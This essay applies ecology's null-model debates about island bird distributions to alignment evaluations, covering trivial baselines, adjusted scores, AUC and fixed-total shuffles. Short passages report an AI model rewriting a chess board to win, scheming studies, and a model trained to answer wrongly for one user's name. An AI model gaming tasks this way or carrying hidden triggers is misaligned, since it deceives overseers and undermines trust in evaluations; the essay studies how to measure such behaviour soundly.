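# Null models for deciding whether an alignment evaluation measures anything beyond trivial heuristics

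## What is a null model, and why would an alignment evaluation need one?

A null model is a procedure that produces results with the mechanism of interest deliberately left out, so that researchers can see what their data would look like without it. The method has a long history in ecology. Ecologists kept finding patterns that seemed to result from competition between species, and since the 1970s they have argued about how to tell whether such patterns would appear without competition.

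Tests of AI systems raise the same problem. An alignment evaluation tests whether a system behaves as its developers and users intend, such as by telling the truth or refusing to help with serious harm. A system can do well on such a test for reasons unrelated to truth or harm, for instance by always picking the longest answer or refusing every request. A rule like this, which scores points without the ability or trait the test is meant to measure, is a trivial baseline, the AI evaluator's version of a null model.

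### The parts of a test

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. Each problem is an item, and the answer that the benchmark treats as correct is the reference. The metric turns a system's answers into a score, here by counting how many match the reference exactly. The construct is the ability or trait that the benchmark's makers want to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, GSM8K's construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

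Researchers observe a score and need an argument to connect it to the construct, which nobody observes directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks to intelligence tests, with models as the test takers, and conclude that a score supports rather little without further assumptions. If the items are a fair and large enough sample, and the model did not train on them, the score is a good estimate of how the model would do on more items from the same source. Any claim about the construct needs extra premises that researchers have to defend.

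An artifact is a feature of the test items that predicts the right answer but is not part of the construct. Suppose the writers of a truthfulness test worked carefully on the true answers, adding qualifications and dates, but wrote the false ones quickly, so that length predicts truth. Fresh items will not expose the problem if the same people write them in the same way, because a model that prefers long answers will do just as well on those. The narrow inference that Freiesleben and Zezulka allow still holds, but the claim about truthfulness is wrong.

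Something like this may have happened with datasets of deceptive writing. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), classifiers struggled most with a German collection of texts whose writers argued against their own beliefs. Another dataset, DEC_OP, seems to contain stylistic patterns that correlate with the labels "deceptive" and "truthful" and are easier for classifiers to pick up than the patterns in the other collections. A good result on DEC_OP is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can recognise deception in other texts.

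### What the null model leaves out

A null model is "a pattern-generating model" that randomises ecological data or samples at random from a known or imagined distribution. This standard definition comes from a 1996 book by the ecologists Nicholas Gotelli and Gary Graves, and Gotelli repeats it in *Research frontiers in null model analysis* (2001). Anyone who builds a null model has to decide what to hold constant, what to randomise or remove, and which statistic to compare between the real data and the null data.

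An old puzzle about islands illustrates the three choices. Islands usually have fewer species per genus than mainlands do, and ecologists took this as a sign of competition because they thought close relatives crowd each other out. But islands also have fewer species in total, and any small set of species will contain few members of any one genus. In 1929 Maillefer drew plant species from a shuffled deck of cards to see how many genera a small community would have by chance. Maillefer held the number of species constant, randomized which species were drawn, and used the number of genera as the statistic. According to Gotelli, later re-analyses suggest that islands have slightly more species per genus than random draws would give, the opposite of what competition theory predicts.

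The same method works for a test. The researcher keeps the items, the references and the metric the same, replaces the model with a rule that uses only the length of each answer, and compares the two accuracies. Ecologists typically generate a thousand or more null communities and check where the real value falls among them. But the rule "pick the longer answer" makes the same choices every time and yields a single number, so the researcher has to resample the items to get a spread.

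The length rule can serve as a null model even though nothing about it is random. In ecology, Gotelli points out, the null hypothesis is that the structure of communities is random with respect to the mechanism under test, not that communities lack all structure. A null model may therefore contain as much structure as the data justify, as long as it leaves that mechanism out. Whether a rule is null depends on what is being tested, a point that the philosopher of science William Bausman makes about scientific models generally in *Modeling* (2018), a study of how ecologists reason with them. The length rule is null for a test of truthfulness, but it would be the very ability measured by a test of whether a system can compare the lengths of two sentences.

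### Guessers, older systems and people

The easiest baseline for evaluators to use is chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. It is the weakest null model because it ignores everything in the item, including the construct being evaluated. A model that beats chance is responding to something in the item, but the score alone doesn't show whether that is the construct.

The chance level also depends on how many attempts a researcher makes. On a hundred two-option items, a single guesser averages 50%, but the best of ten independent guessers averages about 58%, so a researcher who tries ten prompts and reports the best result should not treat 57% as better than chance. Such precautions are not routine. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

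Machine-learning papers also use "baseline" for an older or weaker system. Beating last year's model shows progress on the test, but it cannot show progress in the construct the test is meant to measure. Last year's model may already have had a fair amount of that construct, or may have exploited the same artifact slightly less well. A null model is useful because the researcher knows what it lacks.

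A model's score can also be compared with a human score, which estimates how well someone with the trait does. Keller, Steed and Bergman complain in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that many evaluations lack relevant human or other non-AI baselines, and Bean and colleagues found a human comparison in 32.4% of the benchmarks they examined. If people who presumably have the trait get 80%, the items are answerable and 80% is roughly the score the trait produces. But if the length rule gets 78% on the same items, a model's "human-level" result is almost no evidence of the trait, and the human score alone wouldn't show this.

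Perfect behaviour is also a poor baseline. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, for in effect reporting that models sometimes fall short of perfect alignment. Randomness in a model's outputs and quirks in its inputs would cause some shortfall even without bad intent. For example, one study of AI systems cheating at chess included unexpected moves in its definition of a hack, but an unexpected move may just be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but they object to cases where incompetence would explain the results equally well.

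### Pick the longer answer

Suppose a truthfulness test offers two answers per item. Guessing gets 50%, "pick the longer answer" gets 66%, and the model gets 75%. An adjusted score puts the model's result on a scale where the null model sits at zero and a perfect score at one:

adjusted score = (model score − null score) / (maximum score − null score)

The model's adjusted score is (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.50 against guessing and (75 − 66) / (100 − 66), or about 0.26, against the length rule.

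Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the documentation for a public ranking of language models, uses the same formula with random guessing as the zero point. Weather forecasters have long thought in similar terms. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) defines the "skill" of a forecast as its accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast, such as chance, the long-run climate average, or the assumption that conditions will stay as they are. Allan Murphy's *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992) reports general agreement that the zero point should be the most accurate of the naive methods. By that standard, 0.26 is the figure to publish, at least until someone finds a better trivial rule than length.

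The 0.50 is still correct. With 200 items, 25 points above guessing is about seven standard deviations, so luck is not a serious explanation. Something in the items guides the model's choices. But the length rule scores 0.32 on the same scale, even though it depends only on length, not on truth.

The 0.26 is easier to misread. It means that the length rule left 34 points on the table and the model's total exceeds the rule's by 9. It does not mean that the model used length. Two very different models can produce it on a 200-item test:

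| | Correct where the longer answer is true (132 items) | Correct where the shorter answer is true (68 items) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 132 | 0 | 132 (66%) |
| Model A | 132 | 18 | 150 (75%) |
| Model B | 99 | 51 | 150 (75%) |

Model A picks the longer answer in all but 18 cases. Model B is right 75% of the time, whether the correct answer is longer or shorter, so length seems to play no part in its success. The two models have identical adjusted scores, and only splitting the results by item type shows the difference between them. Model B might still be relying on some other artifact that nobody has thought to check.

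An adjusted score of 0.26 does not mean that about a quarter of the model's performance is truthfulness. Bausman distinguishes null modelling, which tests whether a process has any causal role in a pattern, from what he calls baseline modelling, which divides responsibility for the pattern among processes that everyone already accepts are at work. Dividing responsibility requires more evidence than testing for a causal role. An adjusted score looks like such a division, but in most evaluations nobody has gathered the evidence needed to interpret it that way.

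### AUC and the two kinds of error

In many tests, a classifier ranks cases instead of choosing between two answers. Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve") for these tests, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUC is useful because it isn't inflated when one class is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 messages are harmless, a rule that always answers "harmless" has an accuracy of 90%, but its AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half.

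The other terms come from statistics. A null hypothesis is the claim that nothing of interest is going on, for example that a model's score reflects nothing beyond answer length. A Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which in this example would mean crediting the model with truthfulness it lacks. A Type II error is failing to reject one that is false, which would mean dismissing truthfulness the model has. In a test for scheming, a Type I error would instead mean mistaking noise for scheming.

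The choice of null model affects both risks. An evaluator who compares a model only with guessing will keep mistaking artifacts for traits. But a null model can also include too much. If its "trivial" rule were to pick whichever answer an encyclopedia supports, it would match a truthful model on almost every item. The evaluator would then conclude that the model had shown nothing, when the null model had truthfulness built into it. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012), in *Statistical challenges in null model analysis*, describe a similar trade-off in ecology, where adding constraints to a null model lowers its power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. They prefer to guard against Type I errors, partly because most ecologists would not be satisfied with a biological explanation when a simple random model produces the same pattern, but they acknowledge that some of their colleagues disagree.

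### Traits without a second meter

Forecasters can check their predictions against the next day's weather, and programmers can test code by running it, but alignment researchers have no similar check for honesty. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need, which are ones they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. For instance, developers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues think it likely that such a model is carrying out a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. If a dataset labeled the model's answers "deceptive", those labels would be flawed, and a detector could score well by matching them.

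Summerfield and colleagues offer the ape language research of the 1960s and 1970s as a warning. A flawed test survived for years while trainers judged for themselves whether a chimpanzee's signs amounted to language, with no other measure to check their judgement against. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded and counted the signs of a chimpanzee called Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it. He also asked whether the animals had merely learned that a flurry of signs for food or tickles brings the treat sooner, which was a null model the research had needed years earlier.

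Measures of harmfulness are not much better. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and objected that evaluators treat measures such as refusal rates as if they were real-world outcomes. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) noted that there is often no objective label for an unsafe response, and measured how much the results then depend on the scorer. They collected 13 open models' answers to the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, and scored the same answers using the procedures of five benchmarks. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer marked 97% of the answers unsafe, apparently because it counts almost anything that resembles an answer. The other four marked between about 12% and 45% unsafe.

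## What did ecologists argue about when they argued over null models?

Ecologists first argued over why islands have so few species per genus, a question Maillefer had approached with a shuffled deck of cards. In 1946 the British ecologist Charles Elton read these low species-to-genus ratios as a sign of competition, and C. B. Williams replied in 1947 that random samples of the same size have low ratios too. If a mainland has 100 species in 50 genera, two in each, its ratio is 2. Ten of those species drawn at random will belong to about 9.5 genera on average, a ratio of about 1.05 without any competition.

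Elton needed to compare each island with a random draw of the same size, not with the mainland. Daniel Simberloff did this in 1970 for 180 islands and found that about 70% of the species-to-genus ratios were higher than expected, whereas competition should lower them. Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species co-occurrence*, caution that the ratio may be a weak indicator of competition and that Simberloff's null model gave every species the same chance of colonising an island. But closely related species tend to disperse about equally well, as Zhang (2020) points out in *The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing*. If one pigeon species can reach a remote island, its relatives probably can too. This would raise the ratio even while competition was lowering it, so Simberloff's result does not rule out competition on those islands.

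### Doves that never meet

The main dispute began with Jared Diamond's 1975 study of the birds of New Guinea and nearby islands, especially the Bismarck Archipelago. Diamond proposed "assembly rules" for which species can live together, including a rule that some pairs never do. For example, the cuckoo-doves *Macropygia mackinlayi* and *Macropygia nigrirostris* are ecologically similar and have overlapping ranges, but they never breed on the same island. Diamond called this a checkerboard distribution, because the two ranges interlace like black and white squares, and attributed it to competition for limited resources.

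Edward Connor and Simberloff objected in 1979 that chance might also produce such pairs. Drug researchers can compare treated patients with a control group, but ecologists cannot find an archipelago without competition, so Connor and Simberloff built imaginary ones.

Each imaginary archipelago is a grid with a row for every species and a column for every island, with a 1 where the species lives on the island and a 0 where it doesn't. Connor and Simberloff shuffled the 1s under three constraints. Every island kept its real number of species, and every species kept its real number of islands. A species could also go only to islands whose species count fell within the range it occupies in reality, so a bird known only from species-poor islands never ended up on a species-rich one. They then counted the pairs of species that never shared an island, and compared the count in the real grid with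 the counts in the shuffled ones. They argued that if the real count was not unusual, there was no strong reason to invoke competition.

Connor and Simberloff initially tested other faunas, including the birds of Vanuatu, rather than the Bismarck birds Diamond had studied. They analyzed the Bismarck birds only after Ernst Mayr and Diamond published the records in 2001, as Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013) recount in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*.

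### Three species on four islands

Zhang illustrates the method with a grid small enough to work through by hand, in which each species lives on two islands:

| | Island A | Island B | Island C | Island D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Species b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Species c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Species present | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Species a and b meet on island A, and b and c meet on island D. Species a and c never meet, so the observed number of exclusive pairs is 1.

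There are 2^12, or 4,096, ways to fill the twelve cells without constraints, but only 15 if the row and column totals are fixed. Islands A and D each hold two of the three species, so each lacks one. If both lack the same species, that species has to live on B and C, while the other two share A and D. There are three such grids, one for each species that could be missing from A and D, and each has two pairs of species that never share an island.

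If A and D lack different species, the third species lives on both. The other two species each live on one of those islands and need one more, so one goes on B and the other on C. There are six ways to choose which species A and D lack and two ways to assign B and C, which makes 12 grids. In each, only one pair of species never shares an island.

The mean number of exclusive pairs is therefore (12 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 15 = 1.2. The observed value of 1 is slightly lower, whereas competition should make it higher. But this test could not have detected competition whatever the data, because the most extreme result possible, two exclusive pairs, has a probability of 3/15, or 20%. Researchers usually reject a null hypothesis only when a result at least as extreme as theirs has a probability below 5%. Four two-option questions would likewise be too few to show that a language model beats guessing, since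 random guessing gets all four right 6.25% of the time.

These figures leave out Connor and Simberloff's rule about the range of islands a species may occupy. In Zhang's grid, species b lives only on islands with two species, so the rule allows it only on islands A and D. Six of the 15 grids satisfy the rule, and two of those have two exclusive pairs. The probability of the most extreme result therefore rises to one in three, which leaves the test even further from being able to give a significant result.

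Real archipelagoes are much larger, and tests on them can reject a null hypothesis. Connor and colleagues analysed Bismarck data covering 150 species on 41 islands. Nobody can list every possible grid of that size, so researchers sample them, often drawing a thousand. The small example still shows why a failure to reject means little until someone works out what the test could have detected.

### Dilution and hidden competition

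Diamond and Michael Gilpin published seven criticisms of the 1979 method in 1982. According to Zhang, two of them drew the most attention.

One objection was that the method diluted the evidence. Competition is most likely within a guild, a group of species that use the same resources in similar ways, but Connor and Simberloff had counted pairs across whole faunas. By their own later figures, the Bismarck birds form 11,175 pairs, of which only 102 belong to the same genus. Of the 1,511 pairs that never share an island, 27 are in the same genus. If competition had separated twice as many same-genus pairs, 54 instead of 27, the total of 1,511 would have risen by less than 2%.

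Connor and Simberloff eventually accepted this criticism. In their 2013 analysis with Michael Collins, they looked for competition only among pairs of species from the same genus or guild, a restriction they describe as standard practice. Testing fewer pairs gives the test less power. Vanuatu, for example, has only 12 pairs of bird species from the same genus.

The same problem can arise in an AI evaluation. If only 1% of the items in an honesty test give a model any reason to lie, a model that lies on all of those items can still score 99%, close to an honest model's score. Reporting those items separately removes the dilution but leaves far fewer answers to judge by.

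Diamond and Gilpin also objected that the constraints might already reflect the effects of competition. If competitors had driven a bird from half its islands, its row total would be half as large, and every shuffled grid would have that same reduced total. Robert Colwell and David Winkler later called this kind of problem the Narcissus effect.

As an extreme example of the objection, suppose two species compete so strongly that each of four islands holds only one of them, and each species ends up with two islands. A null model that fixes those totals allows six possible grids, and the two species never share an island in any of them. Competition alone produced the real checkerboard pattern, but the species share no fewer islands than the null model predicts.

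This objection did not lead to a similar concession. Connor and colleagues still fixed both sets of totals in 2013, and Zhang considers it an open question whether the problem is fatal. Diamond and Gilpin had argued that a null model should leave out the factor being tested and include every other important factor that shapes the data. Zhang agrees but sees no way to guarantee that a model meets this standard. Random placement removes competition, but it also removes differences in how well birds cross water and which habitats they prefer.

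### Building a convincing case

By 1983 the argument had turned to how ecologists should establish a claim. The theoretical ecologist Joan Roughgarden preferred to build a convincing case for an explanation and did not think researchers had to reject a null hypothesis first. Simberloff and Donald Strong defended null hypotheses.

Simberloff's side worried that ecologists could build a case for competition too easily. Beverly Rathcke warned in 1984 that competition was in danger of becoming a concept that could explain everything. A researcher who collects striking pairs of birds without asking how many would occur without competition can make the case more convincing without improving the evidence. Connor and Simberloff also drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that science advances by trying to falsify hypotheses, and they wanted ecologists to try to falsify the hypothesis of randomness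 first.

"All I've been addressing is the canons of evidence," Simberloff told the journalist Roger Lewin in 1983. He and Connor did not claim that birds never compete. They wrote that year that without further evidence, probably from experiments, nobody could rule out a particular mechanism or conclude that it had operated, which is close to admitting that ecologists would need to build a case after all.

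Zhang separates the demand for better evidence of competition from the demand for a null model, which the dispute had conflated. Connor and Simberloff were right to ask for better evidence, but ecologists could supply it through field observations and experiments without running a null model. Rejecting a null model would not supply it, because something other than competition might explain why the pattern is not random. This seems right, but anyone who cites the pattern itself as evidence still needs a null model. Diamond had inferred competition from the distribution of the birds, and the strength of that inference depends on how often such a distribution arises without competition. An AI evaluator whose only evidence is a benchmark score needs a null model for the same reason.

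### Ninety-six communities

For years the dispute relied on a handful of island bird faunas. Gotelli and McCabe extended it to 96 published grids of species and sites, from small plots in old fields to large oceanic islands. Most of the researchers who collected the data were compiling species lists rather than studying competition, so there was little reason to suspect they had picked communities where competition was strong.

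Gotelli and McCabe shuffled each grid while keeping its row and column totals. They repeatedly chose two species and two sites at random and swapped the entries if this left the totals unchanged. After 1,000 swaps to scramble the original pattern, they used the next 1,000 grids as the null distribution.

They compared the real and shuffled grids on three measures: the number of species pairs that never share a site, the number of different combinations of species found at the sites, and the C-score, which also counts partial avoidance. To calculate the C-score, take each pair of species, multiply the number of sites that have the first but not the second by the number that have the second but not the first, and average the products over all pairs. In Zhang's grid, a and b each occupy one island without the other, which gives 1 × 1 = 1, and so do b and c. Species a and c each occupy two islands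 without the other, which gives 2 × 2 = 4, so the C-score is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2.

To combine results from grids of very different sizes, Gotelli and McCabe calculated a standardised effect size for each:

effect size = (observed value − mean of the null values) / standard deviation of the null values

The effect size for the number of exclusive pairs in Zhang's grid is (1 − 1.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. An effect size of 2 corresponds roughly to significance at the 5% level. The table compares Zhang's example with the averages from the 96 real communities.

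| Measure | If species compete | Zhang's grid (null mean) | Average effect size in 96 communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that never meet | Higher | 1 (1.2) | 1.25 |
| Species combinations | Lower | 4 (3.6) | −0.63 |
| C-score | Higher | 2 (2.13) | 2.63 |

All three averages were in the direction that Diamond's rules predict, and each differed from zero (p < 0.001). But the average effect for exclusive pairs was only 1.25, well short of 2, so a typical community alone would not have given a significant result on that measure. A debate about a few archipelagoes could therefore easily go on for decades.

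The communities were not limited to guilds, and the shuffling preserved the totals that Diamond and Gilpin suspected were masking competition. According to the two objections from 1982, both features should have made competition harder to detect. The null model that Connor and Simberloff had used against Diamond still supported the pattern he had described, at least across these communities.

Gotelli and McCabe concluded that species in most natural communities occur together less often than expected by chance. They thought this settled the controversy over the pattern, but not over its cause. Two species may occur apart because they compete, because they prefer different habitats, or because they evolved in different places and never spread into each other's range. Grids of 1s and 0s can't distinguish between these explanations.

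The effects were also larger for birds, mammals and plants than for most cold-blooded animals, with ants as the exception. Ecologists widely believe that competition structures ant communities, so this pattern fits Diamond's theory. But there were only three grids for ants, and Gotelli and McCabe also list explanations other than competition, such as differences in how researchers collect and classify species. The C-score effects did not differ significantly between islands and continents, or with latitude or the size of the sites.

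### What counts as a checkerboard?

Diamond later used null models himself. In *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species* (2009), Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm counted how often each pair of bird species shared an island and compared that count with the pair's counts in a million random communities. By then, ecologists disagreed more about what a null model should measure than about whether to use one.

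A grid of 1s and 0s doesn't record where the islands are. Two species that never share an island because one lives in the north of an archipelago and the other in the south look the same in the grid as two species on alternating islands. Collins, Simberloff and Connor (2011), in *Binary matrices and checkerboard distributions of birds in the Bismarck Archipelago*, called the north-south kind "regionally allopatric". Diamond had meant the alternating kind. In 2013 Connor and Simberloff accepted part of the blame for the confusion, because they had introduced the grid to describe the problem. Lewi Stone and colleagues had pointed out in 1996 that ecologists needed to include geographic ranges, but ecologists went on counting exclusive pairs.

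Connor and colleagues defined a "true checkerboard" more strictly, as a pair of species that never share an island, that both occur in at least one of the same island groups, and whose ranges overlap more than expected if the two were distributed independently. They drew each species' range as the smallest convex outline around all the islands where it lives. They measured overlap as the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, adjusted for differences in size. They then shuffled the birds 1,000 times, allowing each species to move only within the island groups where it occurs. Vanuatu has no defined island groups, so they dropped the island-group requirement there.

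| Pairs in the same genus | Vanuatu | Bismarcks | Solomons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 12 | 102 | 97 |
| Never share an island | 0 | 27 | 23 |
| Never share an island, but ranges overlap | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| True checkerboards: overlap above the null mean | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| True checkerboards: overlap in the top fifth of null values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 50 pairs that would be checkerboards by a simple count, 36 have ranges that do not overlap at all, and only two meet even the looser version of the new definition. Connor and colleagues do not rule out competition between these birds, but they conclude that it does not strongly affect which islands the birds live on.

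The test had limited power. Connor and colleagues estimated that it would detect a single true checkerboard within a genus in the Bismarcks only 54% of the time, and three of them 75% of the time. They accept that they could have missed one or two pairs. But only ten candidates were left in the Bismarcks and four in the Solomons, so they can reasonably reject the idea that checkerboards are widespread among close relatives.

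Another of their arguments is weaker because it relies on raw counts. Most of the true checkerboards they found were between species from different genera, which are unlikely to compete, so they ask why anyone should blame competition for the rest. But about a hundred times as many pairs come from different genera as from the same genus. By the looser definition, the Bismarcks have 11 true checkerboards among the 11,073 pairs from different genera and 2 among the 102 pairs within a genus, so the rate is about twenty times higher within a genus. Two pairs are very little evidence, though, and neither passes the stricter test. Connor and colleagues have better support for their view in a comparison of how range overlap relates to the number of shared islands, which found no significant difference between related and unrelated pairs in any of the archipelagoes.

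The missing map also makes Gotelli and McCabe's result weaker evidence of competition, because their measures cannot distinguish species that alternate across a region from species that live in different parts of it. Their finding that species share sites less often than chance would predict still holds, but geography may explain an unknown part of it. AI evaluators can make the same mistake if they choose a null model carefully but use a metric that omits part of their claim. For example, a test might show that a model makes false statements more often than chance without measuring whether the model knew they were false.

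In 2015, Diamond, Stuart Pimm and James Sanderson criticized Connor and colleagues for treating the archipelagoes separately instead of using each species' entire range, for not plotting the ranges, and for ignoring vagrants, the birds that turn up on an island without settling there. Their main example was again the two cuckoo-doves, whose distribution map they thought called for an explanation involving competition.

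Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2015), in *The Checkered History of Checkerboard Distributions: Reply*, answered that Diamond had originally inferred competition by looking at a map. The doves occur in the same island group and never share an island, but their ranges do not overlap significantly more than expected. Connor and colleagues doubted that using entire ranges would change this, but neither they nor their critics had run that analysis.

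They replied that vagrants may fail to settle because too few arrive, the habitat is wrong, predators kill them or they are unlucky. That is true, but if a species keeps turning up on an island where it doesn't breed, we can rule out one rival explanation, that it cannot get there.

Forty years after Diamond's paper, the two sides still disagreed about his doves. *Another round in Diamond vs. Simberloff* (2013), a post on an ecology blog, concluded more generally that null models are limited by what researchers understand about the processes at work. A reader suggested simulating species that compete in a known way and checking whether the method can tell their distributions from those produced by other processes. Dallas, Melbourne and Hastings take up a closely related question in *When can competition and dispersal lead to checkerboard distributions?*

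AI researchers can try something similar by training a trait into a model and checking whether an evaluation detects it. But they would first have to be sure they had trained in the right trait, which was the difficulty with the model that gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

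## How does the choice of what to hold fixed change the verdict?

Connor and Simberloff's shuffled grids kept the number of species on each island and the number of islands each species occupied. A null model can also keep only one of these totals, or neither, and the same records may support opposite conclusions depending on which totals are fixed.

For example, take ten plant species and two islands with five species each. If all ten species are equally good colonists, each has a 50% chance of living on either island, and the islands should share 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 species on average. Suppose instead that four species spread easily and have an 80% chance of living on each island, while the other six have a 30% chance. Each island still has five species on average, but the expected overlap rises to 4 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.09 = 3.1. If the real islands share three species, that is more than expected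 with equal colonists but less than expected with unequal ones.

### Nested islands

A set of islands is nested if the species on the poorer islands are a subset of those on the richer ones. Wirt Atmar and Bruce Patterson proposed in 1993 that this pattern arises because species go extinct in much the same order on every island. Their null model placed species on islands at random. Gotelli and Ulrich point out that this removed the shared order of extinction, but also any tendency for some species to be common and some islands to be hospitable. Either tendency can make islands look nested.

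Most real grids look significantly nested when compared with an unconstrained null model, but only about 10% do when the null model keeps the row and column totals fixed.

It is tempting to conclude that the stricter figure is the right one. But consider a perfectly nested archipelago:

| | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 | Island 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
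| Species b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Species c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Species d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Species e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are 3,268,760 ways to place fifteen 1s in 25 cells, and 31,020 of them, just under 1%, are perfectly nested. This grid is therefore significantly nested against an unconstrained null model.

If the totals are fixed, no other grid is possible. Species a has to live on all five islands, which fills island 5, the one with room for a single species. Species b then has to take the other four islands, which fills island 4, and so on down the table. Every "random" grid is identical to the real one, so the probability of a result at least this nested is 100%. A perfectly nested archipelago would therefore fail the test, even if orderly extinction had produced it. The 10% figure is the share of grids that are more nested than their totals already make them,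 not an estimate of how often orderly extinction happens.

Two analyses that use the same null model can still reach different results if they measure the pattern differently. Gotelli and Ulrich describe a grid of ten species and six sites that they tested with three popular measures of nestedness. The grid was significantly nested (p = 0.01) by one measure, which counts the fewest gaps that would have to be filled to make the grid perfectly nested. It was significantly the opposite (p = 0.01) by another measure, and neither (p = 0.15) by the third. The measures disagreed in this way under both the loosest and the strictest null models.

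### Jack Horner and Narcissus

Wilson (1995), in *Null models for assembly rules*, called the fault of holding too little fixed the "Jack Horner effect", after the nursery rhyme character who sticks his thumb into a pie and pulls out a plum. An ecologist with a loose null model will also nearly always find something, because real communities differ from a completely random grid in many ways that have nothing to do with competition. Treating such a difference as evidence of competition is a Type I error.

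The choice of what to hold fixed probably changed the verdict in a dispute over desert rodents. In 1993 Barry Fox and James Brown reported that desert rodent communities follow a rule about how many species they contain from each functional group (species that get their food in similar ways). Their null model implicitly treated all the species as equally common. According to *Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns* (Gotelli, 2000), the pattern was no longer significant when other researchers reanalysed the data with the species' real frequencies and geographic ranges.

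The Narcissus effect, in which the null model already contains the effect being tested, is the opposite fault and usually leads to a Type II error. Fixed totals can cause it, as Diamond and Gilpin complained, and so can the list of species from which the null model draws. *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models* (Molina and Stone, 2019) quotes Colwell and Winkler's explanation that samples from a "post-competition pool" make competition look weaker than it is, because competition has already shaped the pool.

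Colwell and Winkler argued this in 1984 with simulated communities, in which the researcher decides how the species compete and so knows what a good test should find. Suppose that an archipelago starts with twenty species in ten genera, two in each. Competition then eliminates one species from each of eight genera on every island, leaving twelve species and only two same-genus pairs. Six species drawn at random from the original twenty would include 0.79 same-genus pairs on average, but six drawn from the surviving twelve would include 0.45, a drop of more than 40%. An ecologist who arrives afterwards and draws null communities from the twelve survivors will expect 0.45 pairs, find about that many, and so miss the effect of competition.

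Drawing from the twenty original species would fix this, but nobody has that list, so an ecologist has to guess at it, and the guess becomes part of the null model. Colwell and Winkler accepted this consequence. They wrote that a null hypothesis compares data with "a particular model of the world" rather than with randomness as such, in a passage McClain (2007) quotes when considering how to place species' ranges at random.

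Ecologists have made both mistakes. Weiher (1998) recalls that some null models turned out to have so much biology in their assumptions that a significant result was very unlikely, though he thought later work had shown how to overcome this. Wilson considered the Jack Horner effect the more insidious of the two.

### Which mistake is worse?

Gotelli and Ulrich also worry more about false positives, partly because they prefer simple explanations and partly because of the data biogeographers have to work with. Biogeographers rarely have controlled experiments and often have only the grid itself, so their inferences are already shaky and a cautious test seems prudent.

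Critics reply that this caution is circular if the fixed totals already reflect competition. In 2010, Presley and colleagues recommended that ecologists use the null model with no constraints on totals. Gotelli and Ulrich answered that this model performs badly in trials and risks finding patterns far too often.

The two sides disagree partly about who should bear the burden of proof. Strict constraints put it on those who believe in competition, and loose ones put it on those who doubt it. A preference between Type I and Type II errors can justify either choice, but it can't show whether competition affected the totals of a particular archipelago, which requires evidence about the birds.

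### Testing the null model

Nobody knows how much structure real grids contain, so they can't be used to tell which null model makes fewer mistakes. Gotelli therefore tested null models on artificial grids in 2000. He compared nine ways of shuffling, one for each combination of three treatments of species and three of islands. He treated all species as equally common, weighted them by how widespread they were, or kept each one's exact number of islands, and he treated islands in the same three ways.

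He gave the artificial grids the dimensions of a real one, the 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands, and filled them without any interaction between species. For each of four recipes he made 100 grids, and he tested every grid against 1,000 shuffles of each kind. He counted results in either 5% tail, so a sound test should reject about 10% of these grids. With the C-score, the measure of how far pairs of species avoid each other, the rejection rates were:

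| | Islands equally likely | Islands weighted by number of species | Each island's number of species fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species equally likely | 76% | 73% | 77% |
| Species weighted by how widespread they are | 73% | 56% | 76% |
| Each species' number of islands fixed | 8% | 27% | 10% |

The rates are close to 10% only in the bottom row, and one of the three there is still too high. Holding each island's number of species fixed doesn't help by itself. Connor and Simberloff's approach, in the bottom right corner, works well.

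The real finches have a C-score of 3.79 and 91 pairs of species that never share an island. Competition should push both numbers above their null averages.

| What the shuffle keeps | Average number of exclusive pairs (real value 91) | Average C-score (real value 3.79) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the total of 55 occurrences | 71.2 | 7.21 |
| Each species' number of islands | 94.9 | 2.93 |
| Both sets of totals | 89.3 | 2.75 |

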